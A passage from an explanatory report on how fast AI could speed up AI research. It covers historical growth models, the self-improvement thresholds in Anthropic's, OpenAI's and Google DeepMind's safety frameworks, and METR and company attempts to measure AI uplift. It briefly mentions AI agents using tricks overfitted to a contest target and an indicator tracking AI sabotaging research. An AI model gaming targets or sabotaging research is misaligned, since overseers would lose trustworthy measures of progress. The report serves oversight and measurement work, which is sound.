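In Hanson's model, each new mode of growth was more than a hundred times as fast as the one before. If the next jump were similar, output would double about every two weeks. A 30% threshold is based on the assumption that the agricultural and industrial revolutions raised growth about tenfold, which is less than a tenth of the increase in Hanson's model.

The forecast is fragile because it rests on two jumps between economic modes and a third from the growth of animal brains. Hanson also tried simply adding the modes together, which required a fourth mode and gave a next doubling time of anywhere from 18 days to four years. A doubling every four years is growth of 19% a year, just below the range that Cotra uses to define transformative AI.

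Timing is a further problem. If the industrial mode had lasted for as many doublings of output as hunting or farming did, the preferred model would have put the next jump in 1976 or 1996. The model also implies that the economy is gradually shifting towards growth of nearly 12% a year, but there is no sign of this.

### Guesswork in the ancient data

*Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel, 2020) examined the sources of ancient population estimates and found little support for a long hyperbolic trend. As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all derive from one speculative paragraph in an older book. Archaeological data sets, which he considered better grounded, fitted the trend slightly worse. He thought a single increase in the growth rate around the Industrial Revolution explained the evidence at least as well.

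A modest error in the population estimate for AD 1 is enough to remove the acceleration before modern times. In Kremer's data, world population was 4 million in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500, so average growth rose from 0.037% a year before AD 1 to 0.061% a year between AD 1 and 1500. If the true figure for AD 1 were 50% higher, at 255 million, growth would instead have fallen from 0.042% to 0.034%.

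Kremer, Roodman and Hanson all rely on the same population atlas for much of the period after 10,000 BC, so their models do not confirm one another. Figures for early output are even less certain. Hanson used a series by the economist Brad DeLong, who inferred ancient incomes from population growth. Roodman assumed that people in 10,000 BC lived on $400 a year. He tested his results by raising or lowering all the early figures together, which moved the median date at which projected output becomes infinite by only a few years. This does not test for errors that affect one date and not the next, which can create a false trend.

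Garfinkel also noted that, given recent evidence on research productivity, Kremer's model may no longer predict hyperbolic growth. Combining Kremer's account of population with Jones's equation makes the population growth rate proportional to population p raised to the power λ − β × (1 − α), where 1 − α is land's share of output. If λ/β and land's share are both 1/3, that power is zero and growth is only exponential. However, Kremer considered one third a high estimate of land's share, and with any lower share and the same λ/β, the growth rate rises with population.

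In a reply, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano accepted that the data for AD 1 to 1500 were too noisy to use. He did not think this favoured separate jumps, because the more reliable figures since 1500 show the growth rate rising over several centuries, which a model with a constant rate in each era fits very badly. He also objected that a series of jumps has more adjustable parameters. Hanson's model had an average error of 1.7%, compared with 10% for a hyperbola, but it used eight parameters, while a simple hyperbola has three.

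Roodman's reply to Garfinkel conceded that growth may have accelerated in episodes. When he fitted his model only to data before 1700, output in 1820 was somewhat surprising, with a probability of about 10%. But he argued that episodic growth is not reassuring, because Hanson's jumps also point to a further acceleration. Karnofsky's *A note on historical economic growth*, published on Cold Takes, calls the past data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth.

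The argument about AI workers depends on how adding researchers affects the pace of research, which economists can study with modern data. If the ancient trend is an illusion, the argument loses its historical precedent, but its premises about AI are no less plausible.

### Growth in effective researchers

None of these models provides a threshold for transformative AI. In the hyperbolic models, growth speeds up continuously, so no particular rate marks the start of a new era. Hanson's model has distinct eras, but its predictions for the next era's growth rate range from 19% a year to a doubling every two weeks.

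Jones's equation is more useful because it converts a technology threshold into a growth rate for effective researchers. Effective researchers are human researchers plus AI systems, with each AI system counted by how much research it can replace.

| Annual growth in technology | Growth in researchers if λ/β = 1/3 | Growth in researchers if λ/β = 3/5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 2% |
| 3% | 9% | 5% |
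| 10% | 33% | 17% |
| 30% | 120% | 55% |

The capacity to run virtual researchers doubles every ten months, which is growth of about 130% a year. If AI did all research and the number of virtual researchers kept growing at that pace, technology would eventually grow by about 32% a year, even with the lower ratio. But spending on chips would soon take up an implausibly large share of output unless chips became much cheaper or economic growth also sped up.

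AI has to do a substantial part of the research before its growth rate matters much. Suppose AI systems do as much research as 1% of the world's human researchers, and the number of AI systems grows by 130% a year while the number of human researchers stays constant. The number of effective researchers grows by only 1.3% in the first year. After five and a half years, AI does as much research as humans do, and the number of effective researchers is growing by about 65% a year.

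Technology would respond with a further delay. If λ is 1, β is 3 and growth in researchers jumps to 120% a year, growth in technology takes about four years to rise from 1% to 14%, and eventually reaches 30%. A sustained surge in effective researchers would therefore appear well before the growth it causes. Measuring that surge requires estimating how much human research each AI system replaces, which cannot be determined from a count of chips or copies.

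## What it means to double the rate of AI progress

Some AI companies have set thresholds on the pace of AI research because faster research affects the economy only after a delay. Anthropic's best-known threshold is a doubling of the rate of AI progress. But "research is twice as fast" can refer to at least four quantities, and doubling one of them may barely change another.

Suppose AI halves the time a company's researchers need to write code, which takes up half their working day, and helps with nothing else. Work that took eight hours now takes six, so each researcher gets 1.33 times as much done. Algorithmic progress speeds up by less than that, because researchers also need chips to test their ideas, and the company has no more chips than before. If the pace of algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of research labour, it rises by a factor of 1.15. Models also improve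 because companies train them with more computing power, and faster coding does not speed up that growth. If algorithms account for two-thirds of progress and computing power for the rest, overall capability improves only 1.10 times as fast.

| Quantity | Speedup in the example |
|---|---|
| Speed on a coding task | 2.00 |
| Output per researcher | 1.33 |
| Rate of algorithmic improvement | 1.15 |
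| Rate of improvement in overall capability | 1.10 |

Research uplift is how much more a researcher gets done with AI than without it. The progress multiplier is the current pace of AI improvement divided by the baseline pace. In the example, the uplift is 1.33 and the progress multiplier is 1.10.

Companies can define uplift in several ways. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, prefers to define it by a hypothetical choice. An uplift of four means that a company would be equally happy keeping its present AI or having no AI but staff who did everything four times as fast. Having four times as many staff would be worth much less, since some work has to happen in sequence.

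Time saved on current tasks can greatly overstate uplift. If a researcher has AI make a chart that would take a day to program by hand, the AI saves a day only if the researcher would otherwise have made the chart. A commenter on the Redwood Research post raises this objection to any measure that ignores how AI changes which work a company does.

The same objection applies to the share of work done by AI. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that AI agents at OpenAI do three days' work for every day of work by its human researchers. If all that work were as valuable as the researchers' own, output per researcher would be four times as high. If much of it is work nobody would have bothered to do by hand, the gain is far smaller.

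### From research uplift to the pace of progress

A simple model of AI research combines labour with the computing power available for experiments:

pace of research = constant × labourᵃ × computing power¹⁻ᵃ

If *a* is one half and computing power stays fixed, the pace of research is proportional to the square root of labour. Doubling researchers' productivity then makes research √2, or about 1.41, times as fast, and doubling the pace requires making researchers four times as productive.

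Redwood Research puts *a* at about 0.55. A fourfold uplift would then make AI research about 2.15 times as fast. If a third of AI progress comes from larger training runs, which uplift does not change, overall progress would be about 1.75 times as fast. To double overall progress, research would have to be 2.5 times as fast (2/3 × 2.5 + 1/3 = 2), which requires an uplift of about 5.3.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal opinion, uses the same exponent but calculates that doubling the pace of research alone requires an uplift of about 3.5. Kwa compares this figure with Anthropic's threshold, but Anthropic counts all progress in capability, including gains from larger training runs. The better comparison on this model is therefore 5.3.

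| Basis of the estimate | What doubles | Uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa | Pace of AI research | 3.5 |
| Square-root rule | Pace of AI research | 4 |
| Redwood Research | Overall AI progress | 5.3 |
| AI Futures Project, according to Redwood Research | Overall AI progress | about 8 |

Anthropic's estimate is much higher. In April 2026 the company wrote that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it had observed. Its staff had reported a typical uplift of fourfold in a survey, so the required uplift could be 40-fold. Redwood Research doubts that so large an uplift would only double progress. On its central assumptions, progress would speed up more than fivefold.

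Part of this disagreement may be about what the survey measured. If the true uplift was about 1.55, as Redwood Research guessed, ten times that is 15.5. Redwood Research also considers values of *a* from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, and with those values, doubling overall progress would take an uplift of about 4 to 21. Anthropic's estimate could therefore be reasonable if its staff overrated their own productivity.

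All these figures describe the pace immediately after uplift rises. If ideas get harder to find, as in Jones's equation, a company that reached the required uplift and then stopped improving its AI tools would not keep the doubled pace.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4*, the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, took effect in July 2026. Its threshold for automated AI research has two alternative conditions, one based on substitution and the other on speed.

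The substitution condition requires Anthropic's models to be able to fully replace all its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. If a researcher costs $1 million a year, an AI replacement could cost up to $5 million. Anthropic could meet the condition without dismissing anyone, because it concerns what the models could do. It could also meet the condition without research speeding up, and research could become many times faster without the condition being met if a few people remained indispensable.

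The speed condition has several parts:

- Anthropic observes or expects a doubled rate of progress. A convincing forecast is therefore enough.
- The doubling is in the aggregate capabilities of AI, so a doubling of researchers' output does not qualify.
- The rate is at least double what Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions to research.
- It is also at least double the fastest rate that Anthropic has observed over three or more model generations without such contributions.
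- Automation of research or engineering is plausibly a substantial cause, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or general productivity gains.
- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

Automation need only be a plausible explanation for the speedup, which is a low standard of proof. But a company must double its fastest earlier rate of progress, which is demanding if it has already had a period of very fast progress.

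Anthropic defines doubling the rate of AI progress as making two years' worth of baseline progress in one year. In its example, computing power normally triples each year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so "effective" computing power grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81, so doubling the rate means an 81-fold increase in one year. Doubling the yearly multiplier from 9 to 18 would raise the rate to only ln 18 / ln 9, or about 1.3, times the baseline.

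If computing power still only tripled, algorithms would have to supply the remaining factor of 27, which is three years of normal algorithmic improvement in one (3 × 3 × 3 = 27). Under the square-root rule, tripling the pace of algorithmic improvement takes a ninefold uplift, while doubling it takes a fourfold one. Anthropic chose its figures for illustration, but in general, the more of its progress a company normally gets from extra computing power, the more AI has to speed up algorithmic improvement to double the overall rate.

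Anthropic decides for itself whether it has crossed the threshold. It must get an outside review of its risk report only if it concludes that a model has crossed the threshold and also removes important information from the published version, although its oversight trust can request a review at any time. Anthropic has committed that if it crosses the threshold with a clear lead over its competitors, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risks.

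### How the wording changed

According to the policy's change log (Anthropic, 2026), the March 2025 version had one threshold for AI that fully automates entry-level research and a higher one for AI that dramatically accelerates "effective scaling". Version 3.0, which Anthropic adopted in February 2026, replaced both with a single test of whether a model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one year.

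Readers could take this to mean doubling either the rate at which AI improved or the productivity of researchers. Under the square-root rule, a model that doubled productivity would speed up research by only 41%. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), published in April, clarified that Anthropic meant the rate of improvement and added the ninefold example.

Version 3.1 also replaced the fixed 2018–2024 baseline with the rate that Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. If progress would otherwise have slowed by half, AI could double the rate relative to this baseline just by keeping progress steady. In July, version 3.4 excluded this case by adding the comparison with the fastest earlier rate. Anthropic explained that the threshold is meant to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement, and that a steady rate might just continue. Version 3.4 also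 requires further acceleration to seem likely, whereas version 3.1 required only that it be possible.

An invented example shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Suppose AI improved by 10 points a year on some capability scale between 2018 and 2024, and by 12 points a year during its fastest sustained period without significant AI help. Suppose also that it now improves by 14 points a year, but would improve by 6 without AI help.

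| Version | Rate needed | Doubled rate at 14 points? |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 20 | No |
| 3.1 | 12 | Yes |
| 3.4 | 24 | No |

The July wording makes false alarms less likely, but it could miss a large contribution from AI, as in the example, where AI accounts for more than half of all progress. If whatever was slowing the rest of the work then stopped, progress could speed up abruptly from a state that Anthropic had not counted as dramatic acceleration.

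### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework uses different quantities for its two levels of concern about self-improvement. The High level is based on uplift. A model reaches it if its effect, compared with 2024, is equivalent to giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. If the assistants were as productive as the researchers, they would double research labour, and under the square-root rule research would go at most 1.41 times as fast.

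Meeting the speed condition at the Critical level, a fivefold speedup over 2024, would take a 25-fold uplift under the square-root rule if computing power stayed fixed. OpenAI calls this condition a lagging indicator and the superhuman research-scientist agent a leading one. The company has committed to halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards.

The speed condition was probably still in force in late 2026. In May, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework. But in September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the framework's Critical level for cybersecurity. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally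 flawed* points out that self-improvement was the only tracked category without an outside evaluator in the safety documentation for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has an acceleration level that applies once people have used a model to speed up AI development and progress has accelerated "substantially" from historical rates. It does not define "substantially" as a multiple. A separate automation level applies when a model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost. The company may use its own rate of progress as evidence, reasoning that no other group is likely to put much more effort into automating this research.

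| | Anthropic | OpenAI | *Frontier Safety Framework* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speedup | 2 times | 5 times | "substantially" |
| Quantity | Progress in aggregate capabilities | Time per generational improvement | AI progress |
| Baseline | Expected rate and fastest extended rate, both without significant AI help | 2024 | Historical rates |
| Minimum duration | None stated | Several months | None stated |
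| Alternative based on ability | Replacing all research staff at up to 5 times the cost | Superhuman research-scientist agent | Automating any research team at comparable cost |

A model could easily meet one company's definition and not another's. If AI progressed four times as fast for two years, making eight years' worth of progress, it would probably meet Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's definitions, but it would not meet OpenAI's speed condition.

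### Hard cases

Suppose a company expands its computing power 27-fold in a year, instead of the usual threefold, while its algorithms improve at their normal rate. Its effective computing power rises 81-fold, the same increase as in Anthropic's example of a doubling. This would not meet any of the three definitions, because AI did not cause it.

A speedup is harder to classify when computing power and automation both contribute to it. Kwa imagines computing power growing eightfold over two years while uplift reaches about 3.5. The extra computing power would make research about 2.55 times as fast, and AI would double that speed, for a total of 5.1 times. Under a test that counts only AI's own contribution, this would be just a doubling. For a government trying to keep up with AI, the total speed matters more than its cause. Anthropic's narrower test makes sense for detecting whether AI progress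 is speeding up further AI progress.

Extra staff raise a similar problem. Under the square-root rule, a company could double the pace of research by quadrupling its research staff, if that helped as much as making the existing staff work four times as fast. Anthropic explicitly excludes gains from headcount growth. But if the new staff mostly supervise AI agents, neither the people nor the agents would achieve much alone, and there is no obvious way to divide the credit between them.

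A lucky discovery could also double the rate for a year. If someone found a training method nine times as efficient, and the usual ninefold gain continued, effective computing power would rise 81-fold. A discovery made without AI would not count under any of the definitions. If AI made the discovery, Anthropic could attribute the doubling to automation, but one breakthrough would not show that further acceleration was likely. OpenAI's duration requirement would probably exclude the discovery unless it led to several fast generations. Google DeepMind's definition has no safeguard against counting a single breakthrough.

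A burst caused by automation is hard to judge while it is happening. Anthropic's minimum of three model generations applies only to the earlier period used for comparison, so a doubling could count after a few months if the company expected it to lead to further acceleration. If the rate then returned to normal after a year, Anthropic would have raised a false alarm.

The baseline may also include help from AI. If AI had already sped up progress by a factor of 1.25 during the period that a company treats as free of significant AI help, doubling that rate requires progress 2.5 times as fast as it would be without AI. Anthropic does not say how much help counts as significant. OpenAI's 2024 baseline has the same flaw, but it stays fixed. If a company compared each year only with the one before, a 20% speedup each year would never count as a doubling, even though progress would be twice as fast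 after four years.

Thresholds on the level of capability avoid these problems, because they don't require measuring a baseline rate or identifying a cause. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, proposes shared standards based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before going beyond each level. But a level alone does not show how soon a model will reach the next one, which matters if safeguards take months to build. It can also be hard to tell when a model has passed a level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which announced the policy's February rewrite, reported that models had clearly approached some of the company's capability thresholds, but that its tests could not establish whether they had crossed them.

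## Measuring how much AI contributes to AI research

Anthropic's and OpenAI's speed conditions apply only if AI caused the speedup, so applying them requires an estimate of how much AI contributes. Evaluators have tried to estimate this using randomised trials, staff surveys, records of daily work and tests of research skill. Their results range from a slowdown to a thirteenfold time saving, largely because the methods measure different things.

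### Randomised trials

A randomized trial can estimate how people would have done without AI. From February to June 2025, METR ran one with 16 experienced open-source programmers, who chose tasks from their own projects. METR randomly allowed or banned AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% (METR, 2026), but the programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster. The AI they used is long out of date, but the trial is still the best evidence that people can be wrong about whether AI helps them at all.

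METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the ten people who had also taken part in the first trial and by 4% for the 47 new recruits, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers the results unreliable and thinks they probably understate the benefit, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One held back any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take twenty.

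A trial can miss most of AI's effect if participants leave out a few tasks. Suppose a programmer has five tasks that take 4 hours each by hand and 3.6 hours with AI, and one that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 hours with AI. AI cuts the total from 40 hours to 20. If the programmer submits only the five short tasks, the measured saving is 10%.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. Participants who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. METR could instead assign each person to work entirely with or entirely without AI. This would stop people from withholding particular tasks, but more of them would refuse to join and the results would be less precise. Higher pay and shorter trials might help, but it will get harder to persuade people to work without AI as it becomes more useful.

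Records of AI use are a cheaper substitute. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) uses 5,305 transcripts from seven METR technical staff working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. An AI judge estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and METR compared this with the time the staff actually spent. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5x to 13x. These figures are closer to upper limits on uplift than to estimates of it, because they cover only tasks for which staff chose to use the agent, including some they might never have done by hand.

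### Surveys of speed and value

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers about how AI affected their work. It asked about speed and value separately, since time saved on unimportant work adds little value. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. On three differently worded questions about value, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much value with AI.

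The answers were only partly consistent. METR designed two of the questions to have matching answers, but the answers differed noticeably. Someone who says that last month's work would have taken two months without AI should also say that they would have produced about half as much value that month without it.

The median respondent put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027. METR's first trial was under way in March 2025, and AI was slowing its participants down. Both results could be right because the two groups were different, but the survey's 2025 figure is weak evidence because respondents were recalling the gain a year later.

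METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR tentatively suggests that they knew about the earlier trial and corrected for overconfidence, perhaps too much. METR also looked closely at the seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. Two had published work that METR could inspect, and METR concluded that both had overstated the gain. The sample was also unrepresentative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

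AI companies' internal surveys have had similar problems. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used a staff survey to help argue that its model Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR reviewed the argument and found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. It criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and noted that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons, including its own tests of the model.

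A month later, Anthropic polled 130 research staff about a stronger model, Mythos Preview. The fourfold uplift that Anthropic used in explaining its threshold comes from this poll. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the question concerned output on projects people would have worked on anyway, which should exclude extra work that nobody needed. Anthropic still expects that the true uplift was somewhat lower, partly because respondents may not have thought carefully about the definition. METR recommends that companies ask about value instead of speed, and that they ask managers or people who study productivity, who may judge the gains more soberly than users do.

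### What eight times as much code implies

Activity records don't depend on people's memory. Anthropic reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its engineers merged eight times as much code per day as they had in 2024, and that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged as of May. The company calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Some of the extra code was also for work that people would otherwise have skipped. For example, in April Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The supervising engineer estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same, but Anthropic is unlikely to have assigned anyone to it for that long.

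Kwa nevertheless argues that the figure implies an uplift above two. The simplest version of the argument assumes that research output depends on code and on everything else that researchers do, such as planning experiments and discussing results:

research output = codeᵝ × other workᵝ′, where β′ = 1 − β

If code rises by a factor of *M* and other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of Mᵝ, where β is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. Kwa takes β to be one half, so eight times as much code gives an uplift of √8, or about 2.8.

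This formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of one between coding and other work. The elasticity measures how easily one kind of work can replace the other. If the two were strict complements, like left and right shoes, extra code would be useless without more of the other work. Kwa therefore repeated the calculation for different elasticities.

| Elasticity of substitution | Implied speedup per hour of coding | Implied share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
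|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift hardly changes with how easily code substitutes for other work, because two effects nearly cancel. If code is hard to substitute, researchers respond to faster coding by spending less time on it. They could then produce eight times as much code only if AI had made coding enormously faster, which would also free a great deal of time for other work. If code is easy to substitute, they spend nearly all their time coding, and a much smaller speedup would explain the same amount of code. The cancellation is almost exact when *M* is close to e², or about 7.4, and Anthropic's figure is eight.

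The result is much more sensitive to β. Kwa uses roughly the median of the values that people told him were reasonable. If researchers spent a third of their time coding before AI, the simple formula gives an uplift of exactly 2, and if they spent a quarter, it gives 1.7.

The argument also assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before AI. In METR's first trial, programmers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Kwa tries a central value of 1.83, which reduces the eightfold rise to a 4.4-fold one. With that adjustment, a version of the model where AI speeds up routine code more than important code gives an uplift between 1.84 and 2.08. Nate Rush, a METR colleague, suggested that AI might write 1.5 times as many lines as necessary and that about half the code might have very little value. That would leave roughly 2.5 times as much useful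 code, and the simple formula would give an uplift of about 1.6.

Kwa replies that long-winded code cannot explain most of the recent increase, because AI already wrote most of the code in late 2025. Code per person was 2.5 times its old level then, and rose to 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. This does not answer the objection that much of the code may be of little use. However, the calculation also assumes that AI does not help with other work. If AI made that work 1.3 times as productive, the uplift in the simple formula would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. Kwa's own estimate of about 2.5 is plausible, but it depends on how researchers used to spend their time and how valuable the new code is, both of which Anthropic could measure far better than outsiders can.

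### Agents at work inside OpenAI

OpenAI's ratio of about three days of agent work to each day of human work is also weaker evidence of uplift than it seems. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts the ratio at 3.1 in mid-August and explains that it measures how long agents run, in eight-hour days. That is about 25 hours of running time for each human workday, or roughly one agent running day and night for every researcher at work. The ratio would rise if agents took longer to do the same tasks. It is better evidence of how quickly researchers' habits are changing, since total agent time was still below total human time before June.

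Spending on agents is also large but uneven. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at OpenAI's public prices, and a tenth of the research organisation used more than $7,000 a day. The number of experiments per researcher was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. But the company also had much more computing power, so AI agents may not account for most of the increase.

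Success rates come closer to measuring useful work. OpenAI used an AI classifier and found that agents generally succeeded more often in July than in January on tasks of various lengths. However, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Anthropic counts a session as successful only if Claude needed no corrections, and reports that Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. The two companies' figures are therefore not comparable, and both companies rely on AI to judge whether the AI succeeded. Automatic checks can be too generous. METR's *Notes* summarise a finding that project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written code changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench, a popular programming benchmark.

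OpenAI warns that the pace of research will probably rise more slowly than these measures, because of bottlenecks such as computing power and the tasks hardest to automate. High-level planning still made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote in August.

### The cost of a 1% speedup

Tests of research skill can compare AI directly with people, but the results depend heavily on how much room for improvement the task leaves. When Anthropic asks its models to speed up a program that trains a small AI model, Mythos Preview makes it about 52 times as fast, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The starting program has a lot of room for improvement. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight chips, is much harder because people have already found most of the easy gains.

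Between May 2024 and March 2026, contributors to the speedrun set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to under a minute and a half. METR found that the official history credits AI agents with four of these records, each alongside a human contributor. None of the four used a deeply original idea, but METR notes that they resemble a random sample of recent human records. Four records are also too few to show a difference. Nobody knows how many failed attempts preceded them or how closely people directed the agents.

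METR (2026) then compared what people and agents spend to achieve the same gain. It interviewed two leading contributors, who had put about 140 hours into six records that together made training 9.8% faster. From these interviews and an AI judge's estimates for the other records, METR concluded that a further 1% speedup takes about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500. It defined an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent is more cost-effective than the person only below that budget.

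METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each, including the cost of experiments, to improve on a record set in March 2026 in a contest to make training faster. The apparent gains of the two oldest models were noise. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 about 1.5% faster, whereas people would have gained about 4% for $10,000. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth roughly half of GPT-5.5's gain and 60% of Opus 4.8's. Some of the remaining gain came from tricks fitted too closely to the contest's target to be useful elsewhere.

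The horizons depend strongly on the estimated cost of human work, which is very uncertain:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% speedup | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The comparison is probably unfair to the agents because METR left the contributors' computing costs out of the human figure, while experiments made up 70–90% of most agents' spending. METR also thinks its set-up encouraged waste. However, the comparison may favor the agents if their models were trained on NanoGPT, which OpenAI and Anthropic have neither confirmed nor denied. The runs also measured only agents working alone, and people working with agents might do much better than either would alone.

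### Choosing which experiments to run

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested skill at choosing experiments separately from programming. On eight AI research tasks, a model or a human expert decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while the same coding agent did all the programming. Each attempt could use one chip for 40 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and compared every model with the best human attempt at each task. These results are from July 2026, and newer models are considerably better at choosing experiments.

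Their main measure is the compute multiplier. If the expert needs 40 hours of computing to reach a certain score and the model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Opus 4.8 had a multiplier of 0.84, and the newer Opus 5.5 reached 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Since December 2025 the best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before. Under the square-root rule, making experiments 2.3 times as efficient would make research about 1.5 times as fast, if the result held for a company's own projects and AI chose all the experiments.

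The quality of the final results, measured by the score at the end of the 40 hours, shows no such acceleration. It has doubled steadily every 14.6 months since 2023. Both trends can be true because, if an expert's score barely rises during the last 20 hours, a slightly better model can reach the expert's final score in half the time. The compute multiplier is the right measure of how far AI stretches a fixed supply of chips, but it could exaggerate how much better the resulting research is.

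Jaffe and Sherburn also checked whether the models had new ideas. They found no component that was new to the literature in 540 final submissions from 18 models, or in about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs. The human experts' submissions had none either, so the models were no less original than people on these tasks. The reason may be that 40 hours on one chip is too little for an invention to improve the results.

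Real research is messier than these tasks, which have a clear and quick measure of success. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks this could be chance. Models were also worse than the best experts at recognising when an improvement was only noise. However, an attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, so a company could run many more AI attempts for the same money.

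TasteVal does not test how well a model chooses which problem to work on. Anthropic's TASTE comes closer. It contains 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and the model has to pick the proposal in each pair that experienced researchers preferred. Anthropic estimates that another researcher would agree with the recorded choice 77% of the time. The best model in its August 2026 tests did so 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But TASTE measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which project would succeed.

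### Indicators that outsiders could check

Governments cannot rely on tests of public models alone, because companies may use stronger models internally and decide how much work to give them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 indicators, ranging from benchmark scores to incidents in which AI sabotages research. Four track how a company uses its money, people and computing power.

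| Indicator | Possible sign of automation | Other explanations | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital's share of research spending | Computing takes a growing share | Larger training runs, dearer chips | Audited accounts or confidential reports to a government |
| Use of computing power | The company's own agents use more, relative to customers | More efficient models, changes in demand | Rough estimates from public spending figures |
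| Number of researchers | Fewer people do the same research | Lack of funds, a change of strategy | Public sources such as LinkedIn |
| Researchers' use of time | Less coding and analysis, more directing and checking of AI | New priorities | An outside contractor with access to staff |

Capital's share is the easiest of these to calculate, because companies already record spending on computing and staff separately. If a company spends $3 billion on computing and $1 billion on everything else, the share is 75%. If it then doubles its computing budget for a larger training run, the share rises to 86%, even if AI does no more of the research. A breakdown of computing use would help to distinguish automation from larger training runs, since automation should increase the amount used by the company's own agents. Outsiders can estimate that breakdown only roughly, and companies consider the details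 highly sensitive. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that governments collect both the share and the breakdown confidentially and perhaps publish totals for the whole industry.

The number of researchers is easier to observe from outside but harder to interpret. AI may make each researcher more valuable until it can do the whole job, so a company that is automating quickly might hire more people. Data on how researchers spend their time would be more informative and would help settle the disagreement over Anthropic's code, because Kwa's model implies that researchers now spend from 17% to 95% of their time coding, depending on the elasticity. Collecting these data requires software that classifies what is on researchers' screens, which raises privacy concerns and cannot record thinking they do away from their desks.

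Companies would collect most of the 14 indicators themselves and might understate automation to avoid regulation. Chan and colleagues suggest that outside organisations could run the surveys and measurements to common standards. Even accurate figures could give little warning of an acceleration in research. If AI did almost all of a company's research but one person still had to set the direction, every indicator might show extensive automation while progress remained slow. Automating that last task would barely change the indicators but could make research far faster.

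## Measuring whether AI is improving faster

AI can take over much of a company's research without speeding up progress, so anyone applying a threshold on the rate of progress also has to measure results. Evaluators usually use test scores to place models from different years on one scale, then plot each model's score against its release date and check whether the trend has become steeper.

### Capability indices and time horizons

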